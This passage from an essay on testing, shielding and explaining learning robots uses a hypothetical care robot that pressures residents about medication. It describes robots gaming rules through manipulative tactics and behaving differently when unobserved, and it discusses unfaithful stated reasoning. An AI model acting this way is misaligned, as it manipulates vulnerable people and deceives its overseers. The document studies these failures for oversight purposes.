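An update can also have side effects on a robot's other abilities. *VLA-Retain* (2026) gave two models extra training to cope with new camera angles. X-VLA gained at least 70 percentage points on the new angles in each of three training runs, but lost an average of 4.0 to 7.1 points on everything else. OpenVLA-OFT improved by 1.2 to 3.8 points on everything else, so its result would not have predicted even the direction of the side effect in X-VLA.

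### Skills that an update removes

The side effects can be much worse when a robot learns one task after another. Training on a new task changes the weights that an old skill depended on, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured it on real robots. They taught π0.5 five one-armed tasks in sequence, each from 500 demonstrations, and then tested it on all five. They also tried experience replay, which mixes a sample of the old demonstrations into the training on each new task. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for completing part of a task.

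| Task, in the order taught | Policy trained on this task alone | After all five, without replay | After all five, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot was good at the last task it had learned and poor at the other four. Testing it only on the new task would have made the update look successful. With replay, it forgot almost nothing and even folded towels far better than a policy trained only on towels.

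However, the fix depended on settings that Zhu and colleagues had to find by experiment. They took one training batch in five from the old demonstrations. When they took only one in twenty, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points on average. When they alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, the robot lost two-armed skills while learning one-armed ones, even with one batch in five. They had to increase the share of old demonstrations and favour the two-armed ones.

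Simulated experiments support this. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large models were trained on one task after another. Without replay, their success rates on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 percentage points. With replay, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7. A little retraining could also quickly restore a skill that had seemed lost, which suggests that much of it was still in the weights. If the same holds for bad habits, a care robot that has apparently stopped nagging residents might start again after an unrelated update.

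### The robot's own conduct, and its teachers

A robot's actions also change the situations it meets next. This is how a robot arm's small mistakes build into bigger ones, and in a nursing home people also react to the robot. If a care robot often presses residents to take their medication, some may learn to accept the tablet and hide it under the tongue, and others may start refusing before the robot finishes speaking. Tests from the robot's first week would then no longer represent the refusals it meets in its tenth, even if its policy had stayed the same. A robot that is still learning also learns from the refusals its own habits produced.

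People who teach the robot can mislead it unintentionally. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before starting to move. Diffusion Policy, trained on these recordings, failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut out the pauses and retrained it, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. The policy seems to have learned to stay still from the pauses, but they don't fully explain the failures, because two later copies trained on the uncut recordings started in 12 of 20 attempts, and two of the other designs trained on the same recordings never froze. Someone inspecting the data would have seen the pauses but could not have told which robots would copy them.

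Users can change a robot's behaviour much faster if it takes advice in words. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, a person asked the robot for more clearance while it was moving food, and it raised its arm by 12.8 cm. This is useful when the advice is right, but a visitor who is careless, impatient or after his mother's money might tell the care robot that she always says no at first and never means it. If the robot stores the remark as a lesson, it will affect how the robot treats her after he has gone home. The public quickly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay things its makers never wanted it to learn.

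### What 300 clean trials show

Testing can't remove these sources of surprise, but it can put a number on them. Suppose the care robot handles n refusals in a row without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A failure rate p is implausible if a robot with that rate would be very unlikely to complete all n trials without failing, and the usual threshold is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. A robot that failed 1 per cent of the time would complete 300 trials without failing only about one time in twenty, so the nurse can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

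Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

A rate of serious mistakes below 1 per cent may still be too high. In a large home with ten refusals a day, a rate just below 1 per cent would mean about 36 serious mistakes a year. To show that the rate is under one in ten thousand, the home would need 30,000 trials without a serious mistake, which would take about eight years.

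The trials must also be independent and resemble the cases that matter. If six residents refuse their tablets every evening for fifty days, the 300 refusals give evidence about only six people. Someone must also record the failures correctly. When Cowling checked the operator's scores against the recordings, 27 of the 1,340 were wrong, including 16 failures scored as successes. A scoring error rate of 2 per cent is too high to show a failure rate under 1 per cent.

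For a robot that sometimes fails, similar reasoning gives a range. LEXP's 23 successes in 36 attempts come to 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 48 to 78 per cent. This range treats the attempts as interchangeable, although they covered 12 quite different tasks. The robot failed all three attempts to fold a towel, so the overall rate is a poor guide to its performance on that task. By the formula above, those three failures only rule out success rates over 63 per cent, so they don't prove that it can't fold a towel.

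Small samples also make it hard to notice change. Cowling calculates that two sets of ten attempts must differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation. If the care robot handled eight of ten refusals well last month and five of ten this month, the nurse may be right to worry, but she has very little evidence that anything has changed.

### Retesting after an update

After an update, the 300 clean trials are evidence for the new policy only if the nurse has some reason to think it behaves like the old one. The confidence interval doesn't provide that reason. As *Reverse to Advance* notes, an interval for one policy covers chance in its trials, not variation between training runs. For example, someone could have tested the copy of SmolVLA that started ten times out of ten and then shipped the copy that started twice.

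Retesting can recover the lost evidence, but it takes another 300 trials without a failure to support a claim of "under 1 per cent" again. A robot that meets ten refusals a day and updates every week will meet only 70 under each policy. Even if all 70 go well, they support only a claim of "under about 4 per cent", and by then the next update has arrived. If a robot changes after every refusal, each policy is tried only once.

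Shorter tests can still catch large changes. If the new policy fails 10 per cent of the time, 30 trials have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The manufacturer can also run recordings of past refusals through the new policy and list every case where the robot would now choose differently. The nurse could read that list in an evening and see how the robot's first response had changed, though not what the resident would have done next. The tests also need to include tasks that the update was not supposed to affect, because Zhu and colleagues found the damage in those tasks.

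Some evidence can still apply after an update if people test the updating process as well as each policy. Suppose a manufacturer has issued 60 updates by the same method, tested each one thoroughly, and found none that made the robot worse. The 3/n rule then suggests that fewer than 5 per cent of such updates would make it worse. This assumes that the method, the data and the homes stay much the same, and the record would be expensive to build. But it would partly answer the objection that a robot's track record stops applying each time it learns, because the record of past updates would still apply to the new policy.

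### A shield around the policy

Trials can't prove that a robot will never do something, however many it passes. Engineers who need such a limit have to put it in a part of the system that learning can't change. Alaieri and Vellino proposed a hybrid design of this kind. Its modern form is a shield, a fixed component that checks each action the learned policy selects and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated rule.

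Suppose the nursing home's rule is that the robot may ask a resident at most twice about the same dose. The shield would work like this:

1. The resident refuses for the second time, and the policy proposes asking her again.
2. The proposal goes to the shield before the robot speaks.
3. The shield checks the robot's log, which shows two requests for this dose.
4. A third request would break the rule, so the shield blocks it and substitutes an action that the engineers chose in advance: record the refusal and call a nurse.
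5. The robot saves the blocked proposal, so that engineers can see how often the policy runs into the rule.

The nurse can predict that the robot won't ask a third time without knowing what the policy may have learned since last week, as long as the rule hasn't changed, the log is correct, and every request passes through the shield.

Movements are harder to shield than requests because the shield has to predict where a movement will lead. *CarryOn* (2026) describes an assistance robot whose policy proposes a short series of movements at a time. The shield uses a depth camera to map obstacles, predicts the path of the gripper and whatever it is carrying, and allows only as much of the series as it predicts to be safe. If it blocks even the first movement, the robot backs away a little.

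Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, describe a more mathematical shield for a robot arm. It gives every point in the space around the arm a number, h, which is zero at the surface of an obstacle and positive in free space. It then allows only movements that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The actual h is a smooth function that the program computes from the camera data, but the idea is easier to see if h is simply the distance to the obstacle and α is 1 per second. A robot hand 40 cm from the resident's face may then approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 10 cm it may approach at only 10 cm per second, and at zero it may not approach at all. Of all the movements that satisfy the condition, the shield picks the one closest to what the policy wanted. It applies the condition to points all over the arm, and to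 any object that the arm is holding.

Wilkinson and colleagues added this shield to π0.5 without retraining it. On cluttered simulated tasks, collision avoidance rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent, and the robot completed more of its tasks. They also ran it on a real arm while people reached into its workspace. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested another shield against moving obstacles in simulation. The collision rate fell from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent.

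Constrained reinforcement learning instead builds the limit into the training. The program looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected amount of something unwanted, such as collisions per hour, below a ceiling. This can make collisions rarer, but the ceiling applies to an average, and the robot may exceed it in a situation unlike those in its training. Wilkinson and colleagues chose a separate shield partly for that reason.

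### What the guarantee rests on

A shield's mathematical guarantee holds only under certain conditions, so a shielded robot can still collide. Tests like these show how often it does in practice.

Some of the conditions concern the sensors. Wilkinson and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot never underestimates the size of an obstacle. Agarwal found that the shield provided much less protection if it kept using an obstacle's starting position after the obstacle had moved, and that tracking the obstacle restored most of the protection. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the robot had to infer obstacles' positions from camera images, and collision rates on two tasks remained between 46 and 72 per cent even with a shield. The limit of two requests also depends on detecting each request correctly. If the robot says "Shall we have a little water with this?"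 while holding out the tablet, and its software logs the question as small talk, the count will be wrong and the resident will face a third request.

The shield also needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. *CarryOn* points out that the arm's actual movement differs from the commanded one because the arm may still be moving from the previous command. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that the motors follow the commanded speed closely enough.

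Finally, someone has to write the rule in terms the robot can check. Engineers have tried to relax this requirement by letting people state rules in ordinary language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes shields that learn to apply such rules, including some about the order in which the robot does things. When these shields worked from camera images, the robot kept to the right order in 50 to 80 per cent of trials. A shield that has to learn what a rule means sometimes fails, so the user can again predict only how often the robot will follow the rule.

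Even with these conditions, shields are a good reply to the claim that a robot whose choices depend on experience may allow no prediction. If a shield prevents a robot from asking a third time, people can correctly predict that it never will, even if it keeps learning for years. Whether such predictions are enough for ethically relevant decisions depends on how many of the possible harms a rule can describe.

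### Harms within the rules

A shield works well for collisions because engineers can define them by distance, which a robot can measure. Engineers can also write rules a robot can check about doses, numbers of requests and locked doors. Such a rule against wearing someone down is much harder to write. A care robot that may ask a resident only twice to take a tablet can still learn to wait until she is tired, to mention her daughter in the first request, or to stand by the bed holding out the tablet until she gives in. Engineers can add a rule against any tactic they notice, but if the reward still favours swallowed tablets, the robot will tend to learn another with further training.

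Leaving can also do harm, and it is usually a shield's default action. A robot that has learned to give up at the first "no" would never break the two-request rule, even if a confused resident went without her blood-pressure tablets for a month. The home could add a rule that the robot must call a nurse after two missed doses, but somebody would first have to think of it, and then decide what the robot should do when a clear-headed resident refuses every day and is tired of explaining herself to nurses.

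Other harms appear only across many decisions. Suppose that after a refusal, the robot asks again if the resident has no visitors, but not if she has a watchful family, because families complain. Each request is within the rule, so a nurse who watched any one of them would see nothing wrong. To find the unfairness, she would have to compare how often the robot asks again in each group, with enough refusals from both under the same policy to distinguish a real difference from chance.

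## Explaining a decision from the robot's present policy

Suppose the nurse makes that comparison and finds that the robot asks again far more often when a resident has no visitors. She wants to know why it asked the resident in room 12 again last night. The experiences that shaped the policy are part of the answer, and the next section covers them. The policy itself is a file on a computer that people can examine and run again.

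### What a "why" question may ask

"Why did it press her?" can be a request for several different things. For the resident in room 12, the answers might be:

- Which input mattered: the empty chair beside her bed, which affected the choice more than her face or her words did.
- Which internal feature: a pattern of activity in the network that is strong when a resident hesitates, and that makes a second request more likely.
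- Which goal: getting the tablet swallowed before the end of the round.
- Why it asked again instead of leaving: nobody else was in the room. If her daughter had been sitting in the chair, the robot would have left.

All four answers could be true at once. An engineer who has to fix the robot may want the internal feature, while the daughter will probably want the last one. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain their actions, notes that people who ask "why" usually want to know why one thing happened and not another.

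The goal is the hardest of these to establish. A technician can look up the goal of a robot with a planner, but a single network trained by reward has no written goal to look up. Although its engineers know what they rewarded, the robot may have learned to pursue something that usually went with it. For example, a robot rewarded when someone swallows tablets may have learned to pursue an empty cup.

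Marfil and colleagues also sort questions by what it takes to answer them, using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The nurse can find out from the logs how often the robot presses residents who are alone. Someone has to intervene and watch to learn what it will do if she sends a visitor in. Asking whether it would have left last night if the daughter had been there is asking about something that never happened, and nobody could settle that by experiment with a human carer.

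With a robot, a technician can at least try to find out by loading the version of the policy that acted last night, playing it the recording with the daughter edited into the chair, and seeing which action comes out. If the policy uses random numbers, she runs each version of the scene many times and compares how often it presses. This works only if the manufacturer has kept that version of the policy and any stored record it consulted. Most of the methods below depend on some form of this rerun to produce or check an explanation.

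### Maps of influential inputs

An input map, often called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affected a choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes three ways to make one. In the perturbation approach, a program covers a small patch of the image, runs the policy again and records how much the output changed, then repeats this for every patch. Suppose the care robot's policy gives a second request a probability of 0.80. Covering the resident's face lowers it to 0.75, and covering the empty chair lowers it to 0.30, so the map is bright at the chair. The gradient approach uses the network's equations to calculate how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. The attention approach uses numbers that many networks already compute to set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation.

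A map can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers check it with deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they blank out the regions the map ranks highest, and the output should change quickly if the ranking is right. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore those regions first, and the original output should return quickly.

A nurse might well trust the tidier of two maps even when it does worse on these tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two gradient methods on 200 images, using a network that recognises hand signs. Grad-CAM++ gave compact maps that fitted tightly around the fingers. The older Grad-CAM gave maps that spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond, but they did better on every measure. When the network saw only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its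 confidence dropped by 97.4 per cent on average, because it had also been using the surroundings.

Robots need a harder test because each movement changes what the robot sees next. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reports experiments in which the policy repeated the whole task from the same starting state with some inputs removed. Ranking inputs by their effect on the whole attempt identified the necessary ones better than ranking them by effect on the next movement. But every method scored low when the robot received only the top-ranked inputs. Such a ranking can help show which inputs a robot cannot do without, but it may leave out much of what the robot needs.

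People have also drawn wrong conclusions about strategy from maps. In the Atari game Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce around behind it. Researchers used maps to argue that game-playing agents had learned to exploit such tunnels. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) recounts how Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such explanations in 2020, for instance by mirroring the wall. The explanations often failed, and many were too vague to test. Atrey and her colleagues concluded that maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but should not count as explanations by themselves.

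Editing an image can itself change how the robot behaves. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a protocol that covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background to test whether a robot needs the regions that its attention highlights. The result depends partly on what replaces the covered region. A care robot that has never seen a grey rectangle beside a bed may behave oddly because of the rectangle, which would reveal little about how the chair affects its decisions. Editing a plausible visitor into the image is a better test.

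After an update, an old map is evidence only about the old policy. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an analysis in which the maps of Atari-playing agents gradually moved towards the places where human players look as the agents trained and improved. The technician can make a new map from the same recording without retraining anything. Comparing it with the old one may suggest what the update changed, though both maps would need checking.

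### Features inside the network

As a network processes an image and an instruction, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for activations, or combinations of them, that match something a person can name, called features. They then alter a feature while the robot works to see whether its behaviour changes. Without this test, they would know only that the feature and the behaviour tend to occur together.

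Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with features for speed and height. In the part of the network they studied, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, w, to the layer's output, multiplied by the neuron's current activation, f:

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

The models had originally produced text, so Häon and colleagues could translate each w into the words it made more likely. They grouped neurons whose words related to being fast, slow, high or low. To test a group, they set its neurons' activations to a number they chose and left the other neurons unchanged.

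They first tried this in simulation on OpenVLA, using ten household tasks with ten attempts at each task for every setting. Activating the "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move about 28 per cent further, on average, than activating the "slow" ones. They then used a real arm trained on unlabelled demonstrations that varied in height and speed. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, though in the speed test the arm carried out only the unaltered movements and the program calculated the altered ones. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved high and fast by default. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, so the choice of neurons seems to have mattered where the method worked.

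A technician could look for a similar group in the care robot, lower the group's activations, and see whether the robot stops pressing the resident in room 12. If it does, she has found part of the cause. But Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Finding information in a network does not prove that the network uses it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, examined five vision-language-action models. A simple classifier could use each model's late activations to identify the type of instruction the robot had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Similarly, a technician might find a clear sign of "she refused" in the care robot's network even if the refusal had no effect on what the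 robot did.

A feature may also matter even if switching it off has no effect. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the model. This is probably because several features carry the same information, so the network can do without any one of them.

Their main experiment asked what the activations represent. It went like this:

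1. Record the activations while the robot successfully does task A.
2. Put the robot in a different scene and tell it to do task B.
3. At every time step, overwrite the activations in two layers of the part that generates movements with those recorded during task A.
4. See whether the robot goes to the object for task B or repeats the path from task A.

In simulation, π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5. On a real arm running π0.5, the recorded task took over in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and it never took over without the overwriting. Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on empty air or on whichever block was in the way.

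They conclude that these activations represent places in the workspace, not objects. That fits a failure they describe, in which a robot that reliably put a soup can in a basket dropped it on the floor after someone moved the basket by 5 cm. But the 99.6 per cent is less striking than it sounds, because the overwritten layers were the last two of 18, which left the network almost no calculation to correct the path. Without the overwriting, the same arm went to the moved object. The experiment shows what the late activations contain, but it is much weaker evidence that the robot ignores what it sees in ordinary use.

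Other researchers have looked for individual features that distinguish reacting from replaying. *RoboIRS* (2026) summarises work that separated features for general movements from features tied to particular remembered episodes. Nobody can yet routinely tell a nurse which kind was active in room 12. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), no earlier study had systematically traced how different changes to an instruction affect the calculations inside vision-language-action models.

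Feature labels may remain partly accurate after an update. Häon and colleagues compared one model before and after further training on a particular robot, and found that the training had mostly changed the neurons' links to movements and left their links to words largely unchanged. They also found, however, that a neuron's meaning can shift across models, tasks and time. A manufacturer could start from last month's list of features, but it would have to repeat the alterations on the new policy before relying on any label.

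### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also build a readable imitation of the network without examining its inner workings. They run the policy on many recorded situations, record its choices, and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict those choices. The first question in a tree for the care robot might be whether anyone else is in the room. If so, the tree predicts that the robot will leave. If not, the next question is whether the resident agreed to a second request last time. Marfil and colleagues list a related method, linear model trees, in which each path through the questions ends in a simple formula. Gjærum and colleagues used these trees to answer "what if" questions about opaque models quickly enough for use in real time.

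The usual measure of such a copy is its fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree predicts what the policy actually chooses. Suppose the technician tests the tree on 1,000 refusals that she did not use to build it:

| Residents | Refusals | Tree and policy agree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Confused | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The tree is 95 per cent accurate overall, but only somewhat better than a coin toss for confused residents, whom the nurse worries about most. The overall figure also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the same action. If the robot leaves after 900 of the 1,000 refusals, a tree that always predicts leaving would be 90 per cent accurate without explaining any of the robot's decisions.

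More questions usually make the tree a more accurate copy of the network, up to a point, but a tree with a thousand branches is little easier to read than the network. High fidelity also doesn't establish that the tree and the network base their choices on the same information. Suppose the residents without visitors mostly live in the east wing. A tree that uses the wing may predict the robot's choices very well, even though the network responds to the empty chair and has no information about which wing the robot is in. To find this out, someone has to test the wing and the chair separately, for example by replaying a refusal from the west wing with the chair empty. Maier and colleagues describe the same weakness in XDQN, a readable copy of a game-playing network. The strongest evidence that XDQN was correct was its agreement with the original network, whose workings nobody knew.

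Updating the robot does not update the tree, so the nurse could be reading a description of last month's policy. The technician can check for this by measuring fidelity again on the new policy's choices. If fidelity has fallen, she has to fit a new tree. The new tree may contain quite different questions even if the robot's behaviour has changed only slightly, because small changes in the data can change which question comes first.

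The home could instead retire the network and use the tree to control the robot. The tree would then be the policy, so its fidelity to the network would no longer matter, but the robot might handle confused residents better or worse than before.

### Policies built to be readable

Fuzzy rules are one way to write a readable policy that still responds smoothly to its surroundings. An ordinary rule either applies or doesn't, while a fuzzy rule applies to some degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the care robot has two rules:

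- If the resident is tired, the score for asking again is −1.
- If she has agreed to second requests before, the score is +1.

The robot takes an average of the two scores, weighted by how far each rule applies. If the resident is tired to degree 0.8 and has agreed before to degree 0.4, the result is

(0.8 × −1 + 0.4 × 1) / (0.8 + 0.4) = −0.33

The score is negative, so the robot leaves. If she were tired only to degree 0.2, the score would be +0.33 and the robot would ask again. The nurse can work out both scores by hand, and from the second she can see why the robot left tonight but asked again yesterday.

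Qin and Zhao (2026), in *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation*, used rules of this kind in a wheeled robot that kept learning as it trained on four simulated obstacle courses in turn. As the robot's network turns laser readings into steering, it computes two numbers, called modes, for how strongly the robot favours safety and how strongly it favours efficiency. Fixed fuzzy rules turn the modes into five weights, which set the size of the rewards and penalties in training for such things as moving slowly, turning and coming close to an obstacle.

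Qin and Zhao tracked the robot's modes along one route. At the start, far from the target, the safety and efficiency modes were nearly balanced, at 0.46 and 0.54. When the robot had to turn near some obstacles, the penalty weight for turning fell from 0.68 to 0.35, and the weight for near-collisions rose to 0.73. When it was close to both the target and obstacles, the safety mode rose to 0.76. A person driving the robot might have shifted priorities in much the same way.

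They report a conflict between continued learning and explainability. Staying close to what it already knows and to demonstrated behaviour helps the robot learn a new course quickly without losing old skills. But they argue that meaningful modes form only if the robot is free to explore. They compared two robots in a narrow corridor, where the robot needed to drive straight ahead efficiently. One imitated demonstrations throughout its training, while the other imitated them closely for the first fifth and then only very weakly. Both succeeded about equally often, but the first robot's modes remained geared towards safety, while the second's came to suit the corridor.

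They compromised by using the early switch for all the courses. After the fourth course, the robot succeeded 100, 94, 90 and 89 per cent of the time on courses one to four. A simpler learning method ended with 75, 43, 42 and 80 per cent. Continued learning and readable modes can therefore coexist, at least in a small navigation robot.

The conflict may also be narrower than reported. Qin and Zhao judged the modes by whether they matched how a person would drive. But if a robot has learned from its demonstrators to be cautious everywhere, a mode that always indicates safety may accurately report its priorities. Imitation would then have made those priorities less sensible but no harder to explain.

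The robot is also less readable than the word "fuzzy" suggests, because a neural network does the steering. The network receives the compressed laser readings directly as well as the modes, so it could in principle steer with little use of the modes. Someone could test this by setting the safety mode by hand and measuring whether the robot stays further from obstacles. Another set of 600 fuzzy rules estimates how well an action will turn out, but the robot uses these only in training, and few people would want to read them all.

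A policy that consists entirely of a few readable rules can still be explained after any update, because the nurse can read the new rules. If the rules are fuzzy, a new experience also mainly changes the rules that applied to it, so learning about tired residents will hardly change a rule about alert ones. Qin and Zhao's robot has only part of this benefit. The rules that link modes to weights stay fixed, but training on each course changes both the part that computes the modes and the network that steers. The robot could then drive differently than before at the same safety mode of 0.76.

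### Reasons stated in words

Some robots write out their reasoning before they act. The model receives the camera images and the instruction, writes a few sentences, and then uses those sentences as part of the input for producing a movement. The care robot might write: "The resident is sitting up. She said 'not now'. She often agrees later. Ask again." This is the most convenient kind of explanation because people can read it without tools. But training a model to write good reasons may not make it act on them. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between the plans that such robots write and what their movements achieve.

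Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a robot's stated reasoning functional if it makes the robot perform better, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. In their example, a car encounters a fallen tree in its lane, writes that the next lane is clear and that the markings allow it to cross, and changes lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, the car should carry straight on when someone removes the tree. It should also turn right if someone replaces its written decision to stay in its lane with "turn right".

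A simpler test is to interrupt the model's reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (2025) reports an experiment that forced a robot model to act after none, some or all of its reasoning steps and measured how far each action differed from its final action. A large difference suggests that the missing steps mattered. The difference was notably small when the model had to act before writing anything, so much of the movement seems not to have depended on the reasoning. This is probably because engineers built the model from OpenVLA, which acts without writing reasons.

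Foutter and colleagues tested driving models on a larger scale by checking whether each stage of the reasoning fitted the next. The model first describes the scene, then justifies a manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and produces a path. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked five links, such as whether the description fitted the camera image and whether the path fitted the named manoeuvre. On a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of its judgements, depending on the link. They then compared versions of one model on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany:

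| Training | Path error (lower is better) | Path fits named manoeuvre | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Plus reward for accurate paths and consistent reasoning | 4.32 | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Rewarding consistency helped considerably and made the paths only slightly less accurate, but the best version's reasoning still failed at least one check in nearly 40% of scenes. The improvement may be partly an artefact, because the component that rewarded consistency was trained on Gemini's judgements and Gemini also graded the results.

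Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A model could compute its path directly from the images and write an explanation that fits. If the care robot writes "She said 'not now', so I will ask again" and then asks again, the sentence matches the action, but the robot may have asked because of the empty chair. A nurse can notice when a robot writes "I will respect her refusal" while holding out the tablet. To detect a false reason that matches the action, she needs a technician to change the chair while keeping the resident's words the same.

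Foutter and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 driving scenes. They counted how often a model both identified the hazard in its reasoning and chose a path that responded to it. Their best model did this in 7.6 per cent of scenes, and Alpamayo, an openly available driving model, in 4.6 per cent. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a cyclist in the road, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but it steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. None of the models had been trained on AI-generated images, so they may respond better to real hazards than these low scores suggest.

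An update can change a model's behavior without changing its stated reasons. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 responses from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often drove more accurately even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. So if the care robot gives the same reasons after last night's update as before, the nurse has little evidence that it will make the same choices. Each version needs its own interruption and overwriting tests.

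Some newer models may not produce any sentences to read. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several robot models from 2026 that do their intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words.

### Readable from the start or explained afterwards

Researchers disagree about whether explanations added to a model afterwards are good enough. Those who want readable models from the start argue that nobody can check an explanation of a system whose workings nobody knows. Maier and colleagues argue that systems with known mechanisms are usually too simple to test a method of explanation, while an explanation of a complex system can be plausible, confidently stated and wrong. They cite an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip that engineers understand completely. Even with perfect data, the methods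 produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip was organised.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for an explanation. The explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the inputs it names, and the model's training should have covered such changes. An input map of the care robot could fail the second condition if the robot's training included no images with grey rectangles. The paper proposes training language models to meet both conditions from the start.

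Defenders of added explanations can reply that many failures come from misuse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods for measuring the influence of inputs fail when people use them for questions they were not designed to answer, such as when someone reads a measure of sensitivity as a statement about causes. On this view, researchers should state exactly which question a method is meant to answer. They can also test a single claim without understanding the whole network, as Häon and colleagues did with the "slow" neurons. Requiring every policy to be readable would also rule out the robots that fold laundry and make beds, because they run on very large networks.

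This is a good reply, but in practice a test only checks a claim that somebody has already thought of. The technician can edit the daughter into the chair because the nurse noticed a pattern involving visitors. If the robot had used a short list of readable rules, the nurse could have found "ask again if nobody is watching" there without already suspecting it.

A manufacturer could use a large network for the robot's movements and a few readable rules for deciding whether to press a resident or leave, since that decision has only a handful of outcomes. The rules would still depend on the network to classify a resident as tired, confused or alone. An update could then change which residents the network classifies as confused, and the robot would start pressing different people even though the rules had not changed.

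## Tracing a decision back to the experience behind it

The technician may find that the care robot asked the resident in room 12 again because the chair beside her bed was empty. That explains last night's choice, but the nurse will also want to know why an empty chair has this effect. She can't find out from the policy, because it stores what the robot learned but not the events it learned from. Perhaps the robot once kept asking a resident while her son was in the room, the son complained, and a staff member marked the evening as a failure.

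Marfil and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. The empty chair belongs to the last few seconds of that history, and the son's complaint came earlier. For a frozen system, the earlier history is the same for every copy, so the manufacturer can investigate it once, before release. A robot that learns in use also has its own history, and the nurse needs information about that. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much a past experience contributed to a present decision.

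### Removing an experience and training again

The ideal test is to take the experience away and see what happens:

1. Go back to the policy as it was before the experiences in question.
2. Delete one experience from the record.
3. Train on the rest exactly as before.
4. Show the new policy the same scene and see whether it makes the same choice.

The robot that keeps one number for the value of pressing is simple enough to test by hand. It moves the number halfway towards each outcome and presses if the number is then above 0.2, the value of leaving. Suppose its outcomes were +1, +1 and −1.

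| Outcome removed | Outcomes left | Value of pressing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, −1 | −0.125 | leaves |
| First +1 | +1, −1 | −0.25 | leaves |
| Second +1 | +1, −1 | −0.25 | leaves |
| −1 | +1, +1 | 0.75 | presses |

Only removing the bad evening reverses the decision, although the good evenings also affected the number. The nurse can therefore say that the robot leaves this resident alone because she once became upset when it pressed her.

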